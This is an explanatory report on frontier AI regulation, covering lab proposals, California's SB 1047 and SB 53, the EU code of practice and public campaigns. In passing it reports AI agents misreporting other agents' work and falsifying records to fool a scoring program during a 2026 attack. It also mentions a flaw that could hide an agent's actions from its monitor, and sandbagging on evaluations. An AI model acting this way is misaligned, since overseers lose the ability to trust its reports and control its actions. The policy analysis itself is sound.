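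Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, fears that established labs will write rules that only companies with many lawyers can follow. He adds that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could stop it. The exemption for smaller companies helps with the first problem until one of them approaches the frontier. His point about officials is stronger, because a regulator that can block training could use this power to favour one company or punish a critic. The law would therefore need published criteria and a right of appeal. Amodei does want a clearly defined procedure.

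Both companies have proposed rules that suit them. Pachocki chose a measure on which OpenAI already had years of data, and Anthropic already complies with some of the duties that Amodei wants to impose on others. This self-interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, and there are also disadvantages for both companies. A law with a 90-day wait would burden Anthropic more than its present rule does, and OpenAI gave competitors valuable information when it published its perplexity scores.

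Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but worries that they are too weak, because he has doubts about mandatory tests and audits. Amodei's plan would let regulators block a model, which is the best reply to this worry. But Amodei names no threshold at which they would have to block one, and an agency under political pressure could always decide that the risk was acceptable.

People who want a ban on more powerful AI object to the goal of slowing down, because they think building a superintelligent system more slowly only postpones the disaster if nobody knows how to control it. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz points out that the worry about authoritarian states doesn't apply to a pause that includes them. He would like Amodei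 to say whether he would support such a pause, and to make a better case that safe development is possible.

OpenAI's position is closer to a ban than it first appears, because Altman and Brockman would keep a limit in place even if alignment research succeeded. They think even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. But they would raise the limit as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

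### What the extra time is for

Slowing AI development reduces the risk only if safety work gets further ahead than it otherwise would. For this reason, Amodei, who heads a leading lab, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about how to prevent this. Today's models can do both. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Larsen and colleagues made the same end-time argument in 2022.

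Anthropic says it is using its six weeks to improve its models' alignment by revising the data and tasks it trains them on, and to restrict access to the computers that hold its most sensitive models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the staff Anthropic moved came mainly from the teams that train and run its models. Diario TI adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. That count doesn't show how serious the problems were, and better security mainly prevents theft rather than improving a model's goals.

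The change of staff may matter more than the delay. If 100 people work on alignment for a year, they add 100 researcher-years. A six-week delay of AGI would add as much only if the field had nearly 900 researchers, and a six-week delay at one lab doesn't postpone AGI by six weeks if its rivals carry on. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the transfers, since some of those people will work on security or monitoring and all of them will need to learn a new job. But it also leaves out the fact that their departure slows the work they used to do.

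The 14-day rule has a similar advantage, because it gives alignment researchers the best assistant first. For two weeks, Anthropic can use its newest model for safety research but not to build a successor. The researchers still have to be able to trust the model's work, and METR's investigators found that their AI assistants misreported what other agents had done.

Pachocki is less hopeful that research will keep up. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but not as much as it could speed up pretraining, where advances might come in rapid succession as soon as 2027. He also expects current ways of auditing a model's alignment to work less well, partly because models will become better at recognising tests. He therefore wants labs to stop at a limit until they reach a research milestone, rather than for a fixed number of days. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors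 that read a model's chain of thought.

A limit like this becomes an indefinite pause if labs can't reach the milestone, and they will be under great pressure to declare that they have. But a fixed wait ends on schedule even if researchers have learned nothing. Amodei's proposal to let an agency extend the wait is a reasonable compromise, but the agency would need its own alignment researchers to know when to extend it.

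## California's frontier AI laws

Amodei wants a national law, but California has been trying to regulate frontier AI since early 2024. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced two bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the milder Senate Bill 53 exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have banned companies from releasing models that were too dangerous, while SB 53 requires them to publish and follow their own safety rules.

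### How SB 1047 took shape

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are the outside groups that help write it and gather support for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI risk; the youth organisation Encode Justice; and Economic Security California Action. Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

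The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In the Assembly, the other chamber, much of the work was finding bad wording, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The draft exempted "derivative" models from most duties without requiring that someone else control them, so a developer could have avoided those duties by copying its own model onto other computers. It also required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, which arguably meant only that they should try not to. Another clause excluded harms that would have been about as easy to cause without AI. It might have excused the maker of a robot that stabbed people, since the maker could have stabbed them without the robot. The committee rewrote all three passages.

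A large trade union council supported the bill, as did AI safety groups such as Redwood Research and ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (the later name of SERI MATS). The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations against it, and an association of land title companies was also among the opponents. In August, two of the best-known AI researchers and two other professors wrote to the state's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum for effective regulation" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that it didn't create a licensing regime.

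### Which objections the amendments answered

The Chamber of Commerce was right that the early bill contradicted itself. The bill exempted a model if its developer could show that it had no dangerous capabilities, but the developer had to decide this before training, when there was nothing to test. The committee removed the exemption, so every developer of a large enough model would have to assess it. This resolved the contradiction but made the bill stricter, which the Chamber did not want.

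Open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, feared they would have to build in a kill switch. The committee limited the shutdown requirement to training and to copies the developer controls.

In July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and on 15 August Wiener made a second round of changes. These removed the penalty for perjury and dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The earlier version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The amended bill instead required "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases.

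Two other changes appear in the final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces. The attorney general could fine a developer only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model would take on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on computing, which would have exempted almost every start-up. Writing on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin presented the August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a response to industry, academics and open-source developers.

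The changes won over some critics. A week later, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version the company had asked for, and that its benefits now probably outweighed its costs. In Congress, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had also raised concerns and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the national business lobby, asked Newsom for a veto because it considered the bill premature and likely to duplicate federal work.

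The amendments didn't fully answer the complaint that developers would be responsible for other people's misuse of their models. If someone spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model, the original developer would still have been responsible for the result, yet fine-tuning can change a model very cheaply. The Assembly committee cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or at most about 200,000 tokens, which is one token for every 65 million in the original training. The "reasonable care" standard would not have required developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models this way, but courts would have had to decide what precautions were enough.

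### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, as Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate approved the amended version 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The Senate vote met that threshold, but the Assembly vote was five short of the 54 needed, so the bill depended on Newsom not vetoing it.

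In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model for critical decisions or sensitive data. The California Chamber of Commerce had similarly argued against regulating the technology rather than its risky uses.

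The argument about use is reasonable for most products but poorly fits the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous because of what it can do, even if its developer sells it as a writing assistant. The argument about smaller models is better, though it supports adding a second law for those models more than it supports having no law at all.

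Newsom disagreed that only the federal government should act. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting and said a California-only law might be justified, but he wanted any such law to be based on evidence about where AI was heading.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts. The final version appeared in June 2025 and emphasised transparency, which Wiener may have taken as approval to pursue a new bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In July, Wiener built the report's findings into SB 53. This was good politics, because Newsom, who had stopped the first bill, would find it awkward to reject the advice of experts he had chosen.

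Economic Security California Action and Encode (formerly Encode Justice) again sponsored the bill, along with the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature (2025). Its drafters made further concessions, including dropping a requirement for independent audits. One version would have required the audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

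The table compares the final versions. The text of the new law is in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train, or of expensive fine-tuned versions | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations to train; most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year |
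| Required safeguards | Security, a way to shut the model down and a written safety plan before training; no release or ordinary internal use if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | A published safety framework, which the developer must follow; a public report with each new model |
| Liability | A duty of reasonable care; the attorney general could seek damages and court orders | No new duty of care; a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
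| Audits | Independent, every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Protected whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

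SB 53 leaves the decision to release a model with the company. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in a later analysis, the law doesn't set any particular standard for the framework and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

SB 53's fines are also much smaller. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with $500 million in revenue earns in less than a day. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect, since the state can fine a large developer for a missing report or a broken promise before anyone is hurt. SB 1047's large fines required harm or an imminent threat.

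### What counts as an incident

SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the report would come too late to be much use as a warning.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how uncertain the new definition is. No one is known to have been physically hurt, and the damage wasn't close to the $1 billion that the law treats as catastrophic. So the attack would probably count only under the clause about a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some agents worked on falsifying records, but they were trying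 to fool a scoring program during a hacking test, so OpenAI's lawyers could dispute most parts of the definition. SB 1047's wording would have fitted better, because it covered a model acting on its own and the failure of technical controls, as long as the risk of critical harm had clearly risen.

The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. They protect disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. METR is none of these, so the law probably wouldn't protect what Tomek Korbak told METR before OpenAI fired him. His warnings to managers about losing the ability to monitor agents might be protected, if he had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI's activities posed a specific and substantial danger. He would first have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then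 have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway.

### Who is above the thresholds

Both bills use 10²⁶ calculations as the dividing line. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 1 trillion parameters therefore crosses the line at about 17 trillion tokens. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross it after pretraining.

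The law covers Anthropic, which sells some of the most capable models, has revenue far above $500 million and has written a framework to comply. It would not cover a developer whose largest model was DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Training that model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, based on its 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. In early 2025 DeepSeek used it to build a reasoning model that performed about as well as some of the best American ones. Newsom was therefore right to warn about smaller models when he vetoed the earlier bill, but the one he signed has the same weakness.

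The third group is developers above the computing threshold but below the revenue one. They have to publish basic information about each model, report incidents and avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk. They don't need a safety framework, and the section of the law that sets fines mentions only large developers. So a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing can train a frontier model with few obligations. Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's model is, though it's a good measure of whether the company can afford the paperwork. A subsidiary with little revenue of its own can still count as a large developer, because the law adds together the revenue of affiliated companies.

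Newsom had asked for a law that could keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold by regulation starting in 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year, but they take effect only if the Legislature passes them.

### One framework for the law and another for the company

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as proof that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to.

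Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so every ambitious promise in that document adds legal risk. A lawyer could sensibly advise a company to put modest commitments there and keep the ambitious ones in a voluntary policy. This isn't necessarily bad for safety, since a company that had to put every goal into a binding document might set fewer goals. But it means the legally binding promises are the less demanding ones.

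SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk anywhere, including in its voluntary policy. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A company can weaken the framework the law requires, just as Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Outsiders can check whether a company has published its framework, but they can check little else that the law requires. The law exempts incident reports, and summaries of the risks of companies' internal use of their models, from California's public records act. The state's first anonymised report on incidents isn't due until January 2027, a year after the law took effect, so outsiders can't yet tell how well companies have complied with the duty to report incidents.

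### New York and Congress

Other states have since followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies only to large frontier developers. Comparing it with SB 53 helps show where American policy is heading, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as SB 1047 would have, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also assigns oversight of developers to a dedicated office in the state's financial regulator, whereas SB 53 relies on existing agencies.

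Congress could preempt these laws by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. If the federal law set only minimum requirements, California could still be stricter, but no state could exceed the federal rules if they were set as a maximum. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides any new rules from California's cities and counties on the same subject.

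In 2025, congressional supporters of preemption tried to block state regulation of AI without creating federal rules to replace it, and the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. More recent proposals offer something in return for preemption. Mowshowitz would accept preemption on issues like deepfakes and content labels, but on frontier safety he would allow it only for the specific points that a federal law already covers.

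Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes a bill drafted by the industry in October 2026 that would override some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, although Amodei's essay opposes broad preemption and calls for much stronger powers to block models. Bullock didn't believe the company had backed the draft by mistake. He proposed that someone should write the bill Amodei describes and Anthropic should say publicly whether it supports that bill, which is a fair test.

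Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The bill had not become law by 30 November, when Casar promoted it as an alternative to Amodei's plan. To become law, it would need majorities in both chambers and the signature of a president who had just chosen a voluntary accord, or enough votes to override his veto.

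### What the work required

Hardly any of this work was alignment research. Someone had to notice that "refrain" was too weak, know which committee could fix it and decide which concessions would gain more support than they lost. The sponsors also had to keep a coalition together for two years, through a defeat. Two Assembly committee staff members prepared the analysis that listed so many faults in SB 1047. Technical knowledge helped most on narrow points that any competent machine-learning engineer could have explained, such as how little fine-tuning it takes to change a model.

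Broad support isn't enough to make a bill law. SB 1047 passed both chambers comfortably and had the backing of famous scientists, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 succeeded after its author adopted much of the governor's position. The result was a major loss for anyone who hoped the law would provide more time, because nothing in SB 53 lets California delay a model.

### What the law needs from evaluators

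Alignment researchers and other evaluators become essential once a law is in force. SB 1047 forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it left developers and auditors to work out how to measure that risk. It did require records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. SB 53 requires large developers to define their own thresholds and publish summaries of their test results.

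Even the definitions in SB 53 depend on good tests being available. The law doesn't count the risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, so to show that a model adds to the danger of biological weapons, an evaluator has to compare people who use it with people who have only ordinary sources. If 8 out of 100 people complete a dangerous step with the model and 5 out of 100 do so without it, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the law doesn't provide for a larger study.

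The duty to report deception depends even more directly on alignment research. The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring will have less to report than one with good monitoring. METR and Redwood found a vulnerability at OpenAI that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor, and an incident hidden this way would not have been reported to the state. Regulators could partly correct for this by asking how a company looks for deception as well as how often it finds any.

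Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, think this problem means any system that judges models one at a time would fail. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval would let companies carry on as before while their models were certified as safe. They were criticising Amodei's plan, but their objection would also apply to SB 1047's audits. It applies less to SB 53, under which the state approves nothing. But unreliable tests are at least as good a reason to put the burden of proof on developers, as SB 1047 partly did, as they are to give up on testing.

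## The European Union's code of practice for AI models

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden of proof on developers than California's law does. Its strictest rules for AI models cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, when they pose a *systemic risk*. This is a risk that the abilities of the most advanced models will cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

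Under *Article 55* of the Act, the developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their hardware from attack. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, publishes the article's text.

The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release. The European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore had experts write a code of practice with more detailed instructions, and published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others have to convince the Commission by other adequate means. This arrangement lasts until a formal European standard replaces the code.

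### Nine months of drafting

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Three working groups wrote the safety and security chapter, published as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Matthias Samwald led the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio led the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on governance.

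Companies, civil society groups and independent experts commented on successive drafts. They had until 15 January 2025 to answer a survey on the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). For the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, the drafters also held workshops with the companies that would have to follow the code.

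The code became shorter and less prescriptive as it was drafted. The second draft had key performance indicators for judging whether a company was keeping its commitments, but the third dropped them. The number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final code.

### From identifying a risk to releasing a model

A company that signs the chapter writes a framework describing how it will manage risk, then takes the following steps before putting a model on the market.

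The company must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. It must also look for others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that, for each risk, the company develops scenarios of how the harm could happen and later uses them to help choose safeguards.

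Next, the company evaluates the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It compares the results with tiers of risk it defined in advance, much like the capability thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. The tiers must be measurable, and the company must leave a safety margin. Suppose its next tier for hacking begins when a model completes 50% of a set of tasks, and a new model completes 42%. If the company thinks better elicitation could add 10 percentage points, it should treat the model as having reached the tier.

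Under the code, a company may keep developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Anthropic, which has signed the code, withdrew a similar pledge in February 2026. The code's rule makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a lab could argue that a risk is acceptable because rival models already pose it.

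If the risks are too high, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them with jailbreaks or fine-tuning. Security must be good enough to stop attackers including a group of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million. The company must also guard against insiders, and the code counts AI models as insiders.

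Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

By the release date, the company sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report justifying its decision. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report by the release date and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office therefore doesn't have to approve a model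 before people can use it.

The company must also say who is responsible for managing the risks. In a large company that follows the code's suggested arrangement, the executive who monitors the risks can't also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret this commitment and includes a checklist for companies.

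If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Days to report after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 |

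Reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The attack on Hugging Face easily fits the second row, but lawyers could argue about whether it counts under California's SB 53.

### What a company needs to evaluate a model properly

The Act covers the duty to evaluate models in one sentence, which the code expands into several pages that draw heavily on research. A company might want to show, for example, that its model gives little help to someone making a biological weapon.

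It begins with elicitation, which means the company must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. If they could fine-tune the model or connect it to laboratory software, the company must do so too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what eight developers reported doing. One reported technique is to give the model five attempts at a task and count a single success as a pass. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts would pass this test 83% of the time, which is a better guide than the 30% rate to what an attacker who can keep trying could achieve.

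The company must also minimise the risk that the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. The code's definition of deception includes doing this after detecting the evaluation, so the code incorporates a finding from alignment research. Reading the model's reasoning and training it on correct answers can both help, but neither is fully reliable. The code requires only state-of-the-art techniques, so a company can comply without ruling out sandbagging.

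The code lists "human uplift studies", which compare people with and without the model's help, as one possible method, and suggests showing that a study has enough statistical power to detect an effect. If 5% of people complete a dangerous step without the model and 8% with it, a study needs more than 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, and few companies could organise a study that large before every release.

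Testing safeguards also takes many attempts. To be 95% confident that a jailbreak gets through less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 299 attempts that all fail. The result applies only to the kind of jailbreak tested.

Finally, the company must show that the results are informative about real use. For a biology test, it might compare the results with work in a laboratory. For a loss-of-control test, it would have to address evaluation awareness and would need interpretability researchers to do so, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

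The evaluators, whether employees or outsiders, need suitable qualifications, computing power, time and access to the model, in some cases including its activations. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas AISI had about a week at most to evaluate Sonnet 4.5.

Evaluators have helped companies turn all this into procedures. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework that any developer can copy. The revised version, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws mainly on the code but also on other sources, including SB 53. This is a small sign that the code may influence practice outside Europe, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested when the code came out.

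### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, but none of the leading Chinese labs.

Meta refused to sign the code on 18 July 2025, according to *AI Act*, a commentary by the French law firm UGGC Avocats. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting that the rest would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach.

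A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act. Meta has to meet the same four duties but has no agreed way to show that it does. UGGC Avocats noted that the Commission had promised stricter checks on companies that don't sign. Signing helps a company largely because it then knows what the regulator expects.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Providers of models released before that month have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

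Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

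The AI Office used these powers within the month. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

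On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's attacks by AI agents, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

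Formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the answers. It has not found a breach or fined anyone.

An investigation would have to settle whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, argued that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires companies to assess risks that stem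 from developing a model as well as from selling it. The companies seem to have the stronger argument about the definition. If they win, the law won't cover unreleased research models, however dangerous they are.

Politics may matter as much as the legal arguments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, while civil society groups have urged European leaders to support full enforcement.

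### Cost, immature methods and company discretion

The leading labs were already doing much of what the code requires, though companies complain that it is burdensome. Before the final version appeared, these labs had published safety frameworks and system cards and had let outsiders test some models. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft's measures with such practices. The code allows smaller companies to do less, and it exempts a model from the security rules if a more capable one is already free to download.

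The objection is stronger for companies behind the frontier. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led its drafting said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it or use other criteria. Either change would reduce the burden without weakening the rules for the most capable models.

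Another objection is that the code locks in immature methods. The methods are immature. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had become poor at telling the best models apart.

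The code mostly avoids this problem by requiring the "state of the art" without naming particular tests, so the requirement changes as research improves. Its drafters also recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon would grow roughly 30- to 60-fold in that time, so the AI Office would need to issue guidance much more often.

The exemption for models about as safe as an earlier one is more vulnerable. To use it, a company must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the old one on simple benchmarks. If both models get 99% on an easy test, the scores can't show that the new one is more dangerous. The company must also know of no other reason to expect more risk, but it is less likely to find one if it skips the full evaluation.

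The most serious objection is that the code leaves too much to companies. They set their own tiers, judge their own results and choose their outside evaluators. They have to publish summaries of their reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Defenders can reply that the AI Office sees the reports almost entirely unredacted, can ask for more samples and can test a model itself. The code also says that following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance, so the Commission can reject a company's reasoning.

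That reply depends on having enough officials who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and criticised the Commission's slow hiring. Sixty independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, now help the Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The drafters wanted the Office to recruit permanent staff as Britain's AISI did, by seeking out researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and paying them far more than is usual in government. Many of the people best able to check a lab's claims about loss of control are alignment researchers, so enforcing the code well would mean hiring some of them away from research.

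## Public campaigns about AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Before politicians in California and Brussels passed AI laws, they had to believe that advanced AI was dangerous enough to regulate. Campaigners try to create that belief in four main audiences.

Lab staff can act on a warning without waiting for a law. A researcher who takes the risk seriously can argue for a delay, keep a discovery secret or resign. *Ways to buy time* ranks conversations with lab researchers among its three most important projects, ahead of outreach to academics. People without technical training can help by organising these conversations.

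Campaigners ask academic researchers, who don't decide what a lab releases, to study the problem or to lend their authority by signing a statement. Lawmakers can sponsor a bill, question a minister or vote. Members of the public can sign petitions, write to their representatives and vote, none of which takes technical knowledge.

### From the pause letter to Team Human

| | Request | Signatories |
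|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All labs stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; governments impose a moratorium if they won't | Over 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world treats the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind |
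| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | Over 100,000 people, including Hinton, Wozniak and Prince Harry |
| Team Human, October 2026 | A global slowdown through international agreements | YouTube creators and members of the public |

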